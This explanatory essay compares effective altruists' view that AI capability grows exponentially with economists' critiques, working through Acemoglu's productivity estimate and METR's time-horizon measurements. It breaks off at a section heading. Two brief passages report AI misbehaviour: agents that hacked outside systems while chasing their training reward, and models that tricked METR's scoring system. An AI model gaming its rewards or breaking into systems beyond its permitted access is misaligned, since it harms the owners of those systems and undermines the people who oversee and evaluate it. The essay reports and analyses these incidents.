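# Effective altruists' exponential view of AI and economists' hype critique compared

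## The two camps and the three questions they dispute

Effective altruism is a movement and a field of research whose members try to work out how to do the most good for others with a given amount of money or effort. Over the past decade, many of them have come to see artificial intelligence as the most pressing problem to work on. The exponential view, which is common among them, is that AI capability will keep doubling at a steady or shortening interval and will soon have very large effects. Economists have made much of the case against this view. Their hype critique is that AI's effect on output, or its return to investors, will fall well short of what its promoters claim.

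Writers on both sides often merge three questions: how capable AI will become, how much it will add to economic output, and whether investors will get their money back. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, someone may expect AI to transform the world and still expect investors in the companies building it to lose money.

### Effective altruism and its turn to AI

Staff of Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours coined the name "effective altruism" in 2012 when they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*. Giving What We Can encourages donations to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours gives career advice. The philosopher William MacAskill co-founded all three organizations, according to Forethought's staff profile, *William MacAskill*.

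The movement's online introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, illustrates the reasoning with malaria. Governments in rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save a life, while insecticide-treated bednets in the poorest countries save a child's life for about $5,500. A donor who values both lives equally should therefore buy nets. Effective altruists use the same reasoning to choose which problems to work on, looking for ones that are large, tractable and neglected.

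AI scored highly on scale and neglect. According to the introduction, a few thousand researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values even when they surpass human ability, while hundreds of thousands or perhaps millions work on making AI more powerful. The stakes could match or exceed those of the Industrial Revolution, and in the worst case people could lose control of the systems. Longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, raises the stakes further, because losing control would affect every later generation. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad credits this line of thought with helping to shift the movement's giving from global health towards preventing catastrophe.

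80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016. In 2025 it shifted almost all its new work to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it called AGI by 2030 "plausible" but "far from guaranteed", and admitted that it was taking a bet.

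### What exponential growth means

A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time is constant. If its size today is X and its doubling time is d, its size after time t is X × 2^(t/d). Suppose an AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. It would reach 4 hours after one year, 16 after two, 64 after three, and 1,024 after five, which is about half of a person's working year. The first year adds 3 hours and the fifth adds 768. Errors in the doubling time also compound. If it were twelve months, the AI would reach only 32 hours after five years.

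Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time shrinks. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings take about 39 months instead of 60. Any number of doublings fits inside five years, since 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months, and on paper the quantity becomes infinite at that point. One particular curve that reaches infinity in a finite time is called hyperbolic. People usually have this curve in mind when they speak of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research again. Thorstad notes that a quantity growing at 2% a year needs almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years needs twenty. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the idea of an intelligence explosion to a wide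 readership, machine intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18.

Nothing physical grows exponentially for ever. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model from 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026. In the projection that Thorstad cites, the United Nations expected population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Most growth of this kind turns out to be the steep part of an S-curve, and nobody can tell during that part when the growth will slow.

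Careful holders of the exponential view accept this. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* argues that AI progress depends on exponential growth in investment and in the research workforce, and that both will start to hit limits around 2030, so either AGI arrives by about then or progress slows a good deal. This version of the view requires the doubling to last long enough to reach AGI.

### Who supplies the evidence

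Much of the evidence for the exponential view comes from a few small organisations, and effective altruists founded or fund some of them. These ties vary in strength, and working at one of the organisations does not make someone an effective altruist.

80,000 Hours has the closest tie to effective altruism and says the movement's principles have deeply informed its values. According to its *Our donors* page, it had received about £45 million in donations by January 2026, including over £20 million from Coefficient Giving.

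Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder in the effective altruism world. Its *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that for most of its history the organization acted mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The movement's introduction describes Coefficient Giving as "inspired by effective altruism". According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, it has given more than $4 billion to causes including global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community. Outside donors gave more than $300 million on its advice over two years, mostly to global health, so not every grant is a bet on AGI.

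Epoch AI, which collects data on computing power, costs and performance, relies heavily on this money. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists grants from Coefficient Giving totaling about $47.8 million between June 2022 and October 2026, nearly half of it from October 2026. Epoch also works for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, and says its staff are split on whether advancing AI will be good for the world.

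METR, which measures how long a task an AI agent can finish, is less closely tied to effective altruism. It does not name Coefficient Giving among its supporters. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and it takes no money from AI companies, though it uses their models for free. Still, Barnes appealed for donations to METR in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. One reply suggested that individual effective altruists should probably give elsewhere, partly because METR could raise money from outside the movement.

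The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. The group says its money comes mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. Its chief of staff used to work at EA Funds, an effective altruist grantmaker, and its executive director used to work at OpenAI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also given money to Epoch AI, and METR has received money on the fund's recommendation.

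These three groups share a funder, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be. Moskovitz also had a financial interest in AI as an early investor in the company Anthropic. These ties do not show that any measurement is wrong, and expectations have also shifted outside this circle. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates for AGI over five years.

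### Three economic critiques

Economists belong to no comparable movement, and those who doubt the AI boom do so for different reasons.

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate, expects small effects on productivity: in 2024 he put the total gain from AI over ten years at well under 1%. The measure he used was total factor productivity (TFP), which needs some explanation. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services that a country produces in a period, and GDP growth is its percentage change after allowing for inflation. Some growth comes from more workers or more machines. TFP is output per combined unit of labour and capital, so its growth is whatever those inputs cannot account for. In the usual formula,

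growth of output = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour,

where α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. If output grows by 3%, capital by 4.5% and labour by 0.75%, the inputs account for 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 points, and TFP growth is 1%. A country that fills itself with data centres can therefore raise its GDP without raising its TFP.

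Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford expect AI's effects to be slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that they forecast output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that growth might explode some time after 2100. Over fourteen years, 4% is less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. They expect slow effects because of weak links, which are tasks that nobody can automate or speed up and that hold back everything depending on them.

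Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and the Nobel laureate Paul Krugman worry about overinvestment in capital expenditure (capex), which here mostly means spending on data centres, chips and power. Both have compared the AI boom with the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s. A bubble is a rise in investment and asset prices beyond what later earnings can support, so nobody can prove one while it lasts. Capex also makes the economy look stronger in the meantime, because a new data centre counts towards GDP when its owner builds it, even if it never earns back its cost. Imported chips reduce this effect, since statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP.

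Other economists are undecided or expect far more from AI. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia has urged policymakers to plan for several scenarios, from business as usual to AGI within five years. Robin Hanson of George Mason University argued in 2008 that machines able to replace human workers could make the world economy double in a week to a month. "Economists think AI is hype" and "effective altruists think AGI is imminent" are therefore both poor summaries of the groups' views.

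### Three questions, and how their answers combine

Some of the quarrel disappears once people say what they are forecasting. Sarma and colleagues separate technical capability from deployment, and deployment from the transformation of society. They cite a survey of AI researchers from 2023, in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues treat the second date as one that includes economic deployment. The survey does not quite support that reading, because it put the two questions to different groups of researchers and told those asked about labour to think of feasibility, not adoption. The gap of 69 years is better evidence of how far such forecasts depend on the question. (Even different phrasings of the same definition can shift answers by ten to fifteen years.)

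Clearer definitions do not remove the whole dispute. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, still reach very different conclusions. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the field into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and argue that the two disagree more about how technological change works over the long run than about the technology itself. The argument over Jones and Tonetti's forecast is a good example. They fit their model to more than forty years of data. Coey objects that the last three to five years brought important new information, which may have changed the parameters the model holds fixed. More benchmark scores will not settle how much weight to give those recent years relative to the earlier decades.

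Some views fall between the two positions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over much or even nearly all human work while economies and states continue in recognisable form.

Investors can lose money even when they are right about the technology, because their returns also depend on the price they paid and on who keeps the gains. For example, a company might spend $10 billion on a data centre that lasts five years and expect revenue of $4 billion a year. Leaving running costs aside, it would take in $20 billion and double its money. But if competition and more efficient models pushed the price of AI down to a fifth of what the company expected, while customers used twice as much as expected, revenue would be $1.6 billion a year, or $8 billion in all, and the company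 would lose $2 billion.

| AI capability | Added output | Investors' returns | How this could come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Large | Good | AI companies keep prices well above costs while their customers prosper |
| Strong | Large | Ruinous | Competition passes the gains to customers, or companies run out of credit before revenue arrives |
| Strong | Small for decades | Good or ruinous | Weak links hold back the wider economy; returns depend on what investors paid |
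| Modest | Small | Good | AI companies take revenue from other firms without adding much to the total |
| Modest | Small | Ruinous | The tools disappoint and the spending never pays |
| Modest | Very large | Any | Inconsistent: weak tools cannot transform an economy |

Only the last row is ruled out. AI shares could crash whether AI turns out to be strong or weak, and they could earn good returns without AI changing the world.

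### Dissent among effective altruists

Effective altruists disagree about how much of their work should focus on AI. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) writes that some people expect the movement to fade as AI safety grows into a movement of its own, while others want it to return to causes such as global health and animal welfare. He wants it to work on the whole transition to a society with AGI, including neglected topics such as the welfare of AI systems.

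Thorstad's dissent goes to capability. He formerly worked at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre that the movement's introduction counts among its achievements. His target is the singularity hypothesis, on which self-improving AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. What he rejects is the growth that is supposed to follow. A claim this extraordinary, he says, needs extraordinary evidence, and several things count against it:

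- Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- A single bottleneck can slow a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's component processes and not the rest, it runs at most ten times faster.
- Physical limits intervene. Chips overheat, factories cost billions, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
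- Performance lags behind inputs. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains.

The argument about ideas is the strongest of these, though Thorstad's example also supports the other side. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 even though research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, because companies hired more researchers and spent more money. Believers in an intelligence explosion think AI itself will supply the extra researchers. Thorstad answers that good ideas get harder to find no matter who does the research. That is true, but only measurement can decide whether the supply of AI researchers will grow fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty.

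Events have weakened Thorstad's case on performance. He invited his opponents to name a measure of ability that shows consistent exponential growth, and said that nobody had yet supplied a plausible one. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, is a candidate. Amadori and colleagues cite a doubling time of seven months for it. But it measures something narrower than general intelligence, and a few years of doubling is much less than the sustained growth that Thorstad wants his opponents to prove.

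Yarrow Bouchard dissented on financial grounds in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, posted on the forum in December 2025 as a "time capsule" for readers to open after a crash. Bouchard thought a bubble highly probable but did not predict when it would burst, and compared the expected shock to the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. Bouchard argued that effective altruists share the optimism that drives AI investment, so a crash should make them reconsider it. Bouchard also warned them against avoiding that lesson by reinterpreting a failed forecast until it looks correct or by pushing its date back every year.

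The evidence in the post is uneven. Bouchard cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI, and noted that the forecast date for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, had moved from 2030 to 2033 during 2025. That shift was real, but Sarma and colleagues found that forecast dates had moved earlier over five years. Bouchard also said that progress on AI capabilities was overestimated, but developments in the year since count against that claim. METR used to list finding and fixing new cybersecurity flaws among the things AI would probably do one day, and has removed it because AI systems can now do it.

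The replies to Bouchard show how many effective altruists and economists differ even when they agree on the facts. One reader answered that experts who call AGI "unlikely" may still give it a 10% chance, which is ample reason for a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year to go toward working on it. An economist's central forecast of slow growth is consistent with that argument. Another reader objected that the calculation is incomplete because the money could have gone to preventing nuclear war, and some strategies pursued in the name of AI safety, such as racing China, might raise the danger. The 10% argument shows that the problem deserves attention, but not that any particular project helps.

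Bouchard's inference from a crash to weak AI is harder to defend. One reader pointed out that AI could justify high share prices by making office workers much more productive, without replacing all human labour. A reply on Bouchard's side was that a computer that plays chess badly is certainly nowhere near AGI, even though playing well would not show that it was close. By the same reasoning, if AI cannot deliver the ordinary office software that investors are paying for, it is hardly about to match human beings at everything. This argument works if the crash comes because customers find the tools useless. A crash that began with a price war or too much debt would not show how capable AI is.

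## Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of a small productivity gain

Daron Acemoglu's estimate is the best known on the economists' side, and it is easy to check because it comes from multiplying four numbers. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, put the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) from AI at no more than 0.66% over ten years, or 0.53% after allowing for tasks that are hard for AI to learn. The abstract of an earlier draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave 0.71%. The journal *Economic Policy* published the final version in 2024 and lists it in a 2025 issue, so some writers cite it as Acemoglu (2025).

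Acemoglu accepts the results of earlier experiments, in which people finished some tasks faster with AI. He then estimates how much these gains add up to across a whole economy.

### Hulten's theorem

The method rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a technology makes some tasks cheaper,

TFP gain = share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks.

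If bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and new software makes it 30% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6%. The general form adds this up over every task z:

d ln TFP = ∫ χ(z) π(z) dz,

where χ(z) is the task's share of GDP and π(z) is the proportional cost saving in it. It makes no difference whether the saving comes from software replacing the bookkeeper or from software helping the bookkeeper work faster.

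The formula leaves out the way cheaper bookkeeping will move workers into other jobs and change prices all over the economy. It can omit these effects because, in a competitive economy, a worker or a machine already earns about as much in one use as in the next best one, so shifting a few of them around gains almost nothing. This reasoning requires competitive markets, constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output) and small changes. AI may not meet the last condition. The theorem works well for a modest saving on a small part of the economy, but it gives only a rough estimate for a technology that remakes half of it. A later section covers the growth models that economists use for such large changes.

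### The four inputs

Acemoglu estimated the share of work that AI could affect using a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a database of American occupations. He chose the version of their ratings that covers what language models could do with further software built around them, as well as what they could do at the time. He counted a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of its activities, and weighted occupations by their total wages. Exposed tasks made up 20% of the wage bill, which he treated as 20% of GDP.

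Many of those tasks would cost more to hand over to AI than the firm would save. To estimate the fraction worth automating within ten years, Acemoglu used a study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision (software that interprets images). They found that firms could profitably automate 23% of the exposed vision tasks. Acemoglu applied the same 23% to everything else, including writing and programming. He admits in a footnote that this is "not an innocuous step" and that he had no other source. The share of GDP affected is then 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6%.

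Acemoglu's 27% labour saving is the average of two results. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave office workers writing tasks designed to take 20 to 30 minutes, and those with ChatGPT finished 40% faster. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed customer-service staff as their employer introduced an AI assistant, and found that it made them about 14% faster on average, with no gain for the best fifth. In a third study, programmers using GitHub Copilot built a simple web server 55.8% faster. Acemoglu left it out of the baseline because he thought the task was unusually well suited to the tool.

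Labour is only part of what a task costs. In the industries where the exposed tasks occur it makes up 53.5% of value added, so a 27% saving on labour lowers total cost by 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144, or 14.4%. The whole calculation is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066.

The estimated productivity gain is 0.66% over the decade, or about 0.066 percentage points a year. The paper prints 0.064, which is slightly too low. Adding the programming study raises the ten-year figure to 0.89%. If the cost of computer vision falls by 10% a year, so that 30% of exposed tasks become profitable, the ten-year gain is about 0.9%.

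Acemoglu calls 0.66% an upper bound, partly because he left two obstacles out of the calculation. Fewer than 1.5% of American businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. One study he cites expected digital technologies to show little gain for at least twenty years.

### Harder tasks, and the step to GDP

The experiments tested AI on work that suits it. Acemoglu calls a task easy to learn if success can be measured reliably and depends in a simple way on what one does, as in boiling an egg. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard to learn because the answer depends on the patient's history and there is no large record of correct diagnoses to learn from. On hard tasks, AI has to imitate what people do, so Acemoglu expects it to perform about as well as the average person and to bring smaller savings than on easy tasks.

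To divide the 4,089 exposed tasks, Acemoglu had a research assistant sort a sample by hand, and then used an algorithm trained to match those judgements. Maintaining equipment service records came out as easy with a probability of 0.98, and interviewing credit card applicants with a probability of 0.098. By wages, 72.6% of exposed work was easy. Acemoglu kept the 27% labour saving for that part and assumed 7% for the rest, which is half the customer-service result. He had no data on hard tasks, so the 7% is a guess, and he explains how he arrived at it. With total cost savings of 14.4% and 3.7%, the sum becomes

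0.033 × 0.144 + 0.013 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0053.

(These inputs are rounded, so they give 0.0052 rather than his exact figure.) The paper discusses the distinction at length, but applying it lowers the estimate by only a fifth, from 0.66%.

GDP should rise by more than TFP, because higher productivity attracts investment. If capital grows in step with output, the GDP gain is the TFP gain divided by 0.57, which is one minus capital's 0.43 share of income. GDP then rises by 1.16% over the decade, or 0.93% with the hard tasks included. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 0.90%, which doesn't match its derivation.) A stronger investment response raises the range to 1.4–1.56%. Acemoglu adds that the extra investment comes out of consumption, so it makes people no better off in his model.

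### Which assumption carries the result

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put larger numbers into the same formula in 2024 and got 6.8% over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, shows the two sets of inputs side by side. In the table below, the first row is Acemoglu's estimate, and Aghion and Bunel's is marked with their names. The other rows are illustrations, not forecasts, and most change one or two of Acemoglu's inputs to Aghion and Bunel's values.

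| Inputs | Exposed × profitable × labour saving × labour share | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 | 0.66% |
| Higher labour share | 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 | 0.71% |
| Larger labour saving | 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.40 × 0.535 | 0.98% |
| More tasks profitable | 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.27 × 0.535 | 1.4% |
| More tasks exposed | 0.60 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 | 2.0% |
| More exposed and more profitable | 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.27 × 0.535 | 4.3% |
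| Aghion and Bunel | 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 | 6.8% |
| Very strong AI | 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.535 | 35% |

The estimate depends mostly on the share of GDP affected. Raising that share from 4.6% to 30% multiplies the estimated gain by 6.5, while the other two changes together multiply it by 1.6. Acemoglu agrees that raising this share is the only change that would make a sizeable difference. Labour savings cannot exceed 100%, so even if AI did the same 4.6% of tasks with no labour, the gain would be only 2.5%. The exponential view therefore depends on AI becoming worth using across much more of the economy.

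The formula also can't produce a gain above 53.5% over ten years, or about 4.4% a year, even if every task were exposed and profitable and AI removed the whole labour cost. No choice of inputs produces explosive growth, because the formula covers only savings on existing tasks and has no term for AI speeding up invention. The 0.66% estimate is therefore not evidence against an intelligence explosion, since the calculation assumes there won't be one.

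*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a 2026 Anthropic Institute working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, shows how wide the range of defensible inputs has become. It describes a modest, a substantial and an extreme path to 2030. The MIT Stone Center shows that multiplying four similar inputs comes close to the paper's main results. The modest case is 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.7%, close to Acemoglu's figure but over six years instead of ten. The extreme case is 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 14.4%, compared with 13.4% in the full model. (The cost savings are in logarithms, so 0.80 means a fall of about 55%.) In the extreme case, GDP growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. Chad Jones, one of the paper's five economists, also forecast with Tonetti that output would be 4% higher by 2040, which does not conflict with the paper because its paths are scenarios, not forecasts.

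The banks and consultants Acemoglu set out to answer also predicted much larger gains than he did. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade, which compounds to about 16%. That figure measures output per worker, so it is best compared with Acemoglu's GDP range, and it is still at least ten times higher. McKinsey's forecast of 1.5 to 3.4 points a year for advanced economies includes other kinds of automation, so it isn't directly comparable to his.

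### What the calculation leaves out

Acemoglu lists four ways AI can raise productivity. It can take over tasks, help people with the tasks they keep, improve machines that already do a job, and create new tasks. His estimate includes only the first two. He left out better machines because generative AI affects different work from what robots and older software took over. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases its objection on this list of four.

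Leaving out new tasks is harder to justify, since Acemoglu says they could matter more than savings on old ones. Part of his answer is that nobody has identified them. "I don't think we know those yet," he says in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. He also argues that some will do harm. In a study of students who used TikTok and Instagram, the average user wanted $53 to give up a platform for a month, yet would have paid $19 to get themselves and everyone they knew off it. Acemoglu applied that ratio to an industry worth 2% of GDP and got a welfare loss of 0.72% of GDP, even though measured GDP rose by 2%. (The body of the paper misprints the loss as 0.072%.) He calls the attempt very speculative. The exercise is a fair warning about using GDP to measure welfare, but it gives no reason to expect few useful new tasks.

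For people who expect an intelligence explosion, the most important omission from Acemoglu's estimate is faster science, because the feedback loop they expect depends entirely on research. Acemoglu mentions AI's successes in predicting protein structures and finding new crystals, but says, without giving an estimate, that large-scale advances do not seem likely within ten years. This one-sentence forecast is about AI capability, on which an economist has no special authority. In his favour, a discovery raises TFP only after firms have turned it into cheaper or better products, which can easily take a decade in medicine or materials. Korinek and colleagues include innovation as a separate part of their model.

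### How the inputs have aged

Two of the three productivity experiments used models that OpenAI has long since replaced, GPT-3 for the programmers and ChatGPT-3.5 for the writers. Acemoglu defends the 27% by arguing that it should be too high for other work, because the experiments chose tasks AI was already good at. That was reasonable for the tools of 2023, but it gives no estimate of what much better tools save. Of the four inputs, the 27% is the most clearly out of date.

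Data on real use give far higher estimates. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, compared Acemoglu's inputs with those of the Anthropic Economic Index, a record of how people use the company's models. Both put AI's reach at 18–20% of wages. But laboratory experiments found people working 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, while the usage data suggested 9 to 12 times, which raised the estimated gain from Acemoglu's 0.06 points a year to between 0.7 and 1.2. Adhikari attributes this roughly sixteenfold gap to the speed-up alone. In Acemoglu's formula, the speed-up can explain only part of it, because working ten times as fast saves 90% of the time, which is 3.3 times the 27% saving he used. The rest has to come from other differences, such as dropping the 23% filter or counting extra output per hour instead of time saved. People also choose to use AI for tasks it does well, so the speed-up on those tasks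 will overstate the effect on the average exposed task.

The 20% for exposure has held up better, at least as a description of where people use AI now. Whether it will still be right in 2034 depends on what future systems can do, which we can't determine from current usage. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of a representative sample of American workers and finds that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the variation in who uses AI. It also warns that measures built from chat logs tend to sort conversations into generic activities that span many occupations, which is a reason to be cautious about the usage data too.

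The 23% is still the weakest input, as it was in 2024, because it came from image recognition, while most of the exposed tasks involve text, numbers or code. Evidence on adoption bears on it only indirectly. Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". People use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most occupations fewer than half of the workers use it. AI may not yet be worth using for many of the people who don't use it, even though others with nearly identical jobs do, which would support Acemoglu's low figure. Or many of them may not have learned how to use it, in which case much of the gain is still to come.

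Acemoglu's remark about how few firms had invested in AI is out of date. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report rapidly growing adoption among firms and a sharp rise in data-centre investment, although most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. They judge the effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far, which fits Acemoglu's forecast but would also fit the early years of a much larger gain. A contribution of 0.07 points a year is too small to detect in national statistics, so his forecast could be right for a decade without the data confirming it, though a full point a year would be much easier to detect. The labour share is the only input that nobody seriously disputes. The rival estimates use 57% and 60%, which barely changes the answer.

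### Acemoglu's position in 2026

Acemoglu's estimate has hardly changed since 2024. In June 2026 he told *Fortune* that he expected a TFP gain of roughly 0.55% over the next decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). The 5% is close to the 4.6% he calculated in 2024, so in his view two years of better models have not widened the range of work worth automating. In April 2026 he had also rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation would come within a few years (Hemmadi 2026, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*).

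Acemoglu gave reasons in a July 2026 essay, "Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right" (available in Chinese as 虎嗅网, *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会*, 2026). His main example is speech recognition. The dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95% accurate in 1997, but consumers got almost nothing from it for the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, products aimed at the wrong market and poor compatibility. Acemoglu thinks today's AI has the same shortage of good applications. The comparison works for the slow rebuilding of whole jobs around a tool, but less well for first use, since he notes in his own 2024 paper that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users within two months.

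In the essay, Acemoglu also argues that small gains are partly a choice. He wants companies to build AI that complements workers, such as a tool that predicts where a teacher's pupils will struggle, and he blames the industry's pursuit of full automation for the lack of such tools. His low estimate therefore applies to AI on its present course, and he believes a different course would produce larger gains.

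In September 2026 Acemoglu wrote about the nature of AI rather than its effect on productivity, in a Project Syndicate article on what he calls "distorted intelligence". A Norwegian version, Agenda Magasin's *Vi har bygget en motor*, opens with agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that ended up hacking outside systems. Acemoglu thinks the agents did what their training rewarded, which was to score well on measures that could never fully capture what their designers wanted, whereas many people took the incidents as a sign of approaching superintelligence. By intelligence he means something general and well adapted to its surroundings. Pursuing a goal without supervision doesn't qualify, since plants and insects do it too. He suspects the models are a "brittle house of cards" that will fail more often as people demand more of them.

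The economist Joshua Gans, a co-author of *Prediction Machines*, answered in October, after Acemoglu began posting daily questions about AI on Twitter. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) collects the questions and replies. Gans agrees that people in AI labs build their own preferences into the models, and that the public may not notice. But he rejects the choice between superintelligence and distorted intelligence, because a system can be both superintelligent and distorted. Since Bostrom imagined a machine that turns everything into paperclips, AI safety researchers have worried about an AI that pursues a badly specified goal with great skill.

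Gans has the stronger argument here. Breaking into another organisation's computers takes skill, whatever led the agent to do it, so the incidents are poor evidence that AI is weak. Acemoglu's claim that AI is brittle is separate and can be tested. If he is right, failures should become more common as people give AI longer and more varied work. Firms would then have to keep people checking the output, and the savings in his formula would stay small.

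Acemoglu and Gans also disagree about the remedy. Gans says Acemoglu would restrict AI to safe domains and treat it more like an engineered pathogen than an everyday tool. Gans objects that only a few organisations could then experiment with AI, and that most of its current uses would never have appeared under such limits. He would rather deal with harms as they arise, as societies do with harmful people, and he mentions that strict limits would hurt his own start-up. His approach depends on the harms being small enough to recover from, which people who fear losing control of AI deny.

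Acemoglu's second question was whether experts should decide the direction of AI. He argued for democratic control, and in doing so agreed that AI is "potentially very important and transformative". That view is consistent with his forecast of half a percent, because the forecast covers ten years and measures only output, while his fears for democracy and workers concern how AI distributes power and income.

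## METR's measurements of how long a task AI can finish

People who expect far more from AI than Acemoglu does usually start from a graph by METR. It plots each leading AI model's release date against its time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project called the graph the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. A Google DeepMind engineer described it as many people's introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal. But Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, has said that people read too much into the graph, according to the journalist Derek Thompson.

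### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has built a suite of well over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another bug. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a manager could split the work among 1,000 people.

To time each task, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt it as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

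Next, the AI model makes six attempts at each task. Software around the model lets it run programs and keep working until it finishes or uses up its allowance. Reviewers look for attempts in which the model tricked the scoring system, and correct the scores. METR then plots success against human time and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on short tasks to near zero on long ones. One way to write it is

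p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. Suppose h is 2 hours and β is 0.86. The model then has a 77% chance on a 30-minute task and a 23% chance on an 8-hour one, and the curve crosses 80% at about 24 minutes. These numbers are close to those of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

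A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times start without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, so an experienced employee who already knew it would probably finish sooner.

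### How the doubling time halved

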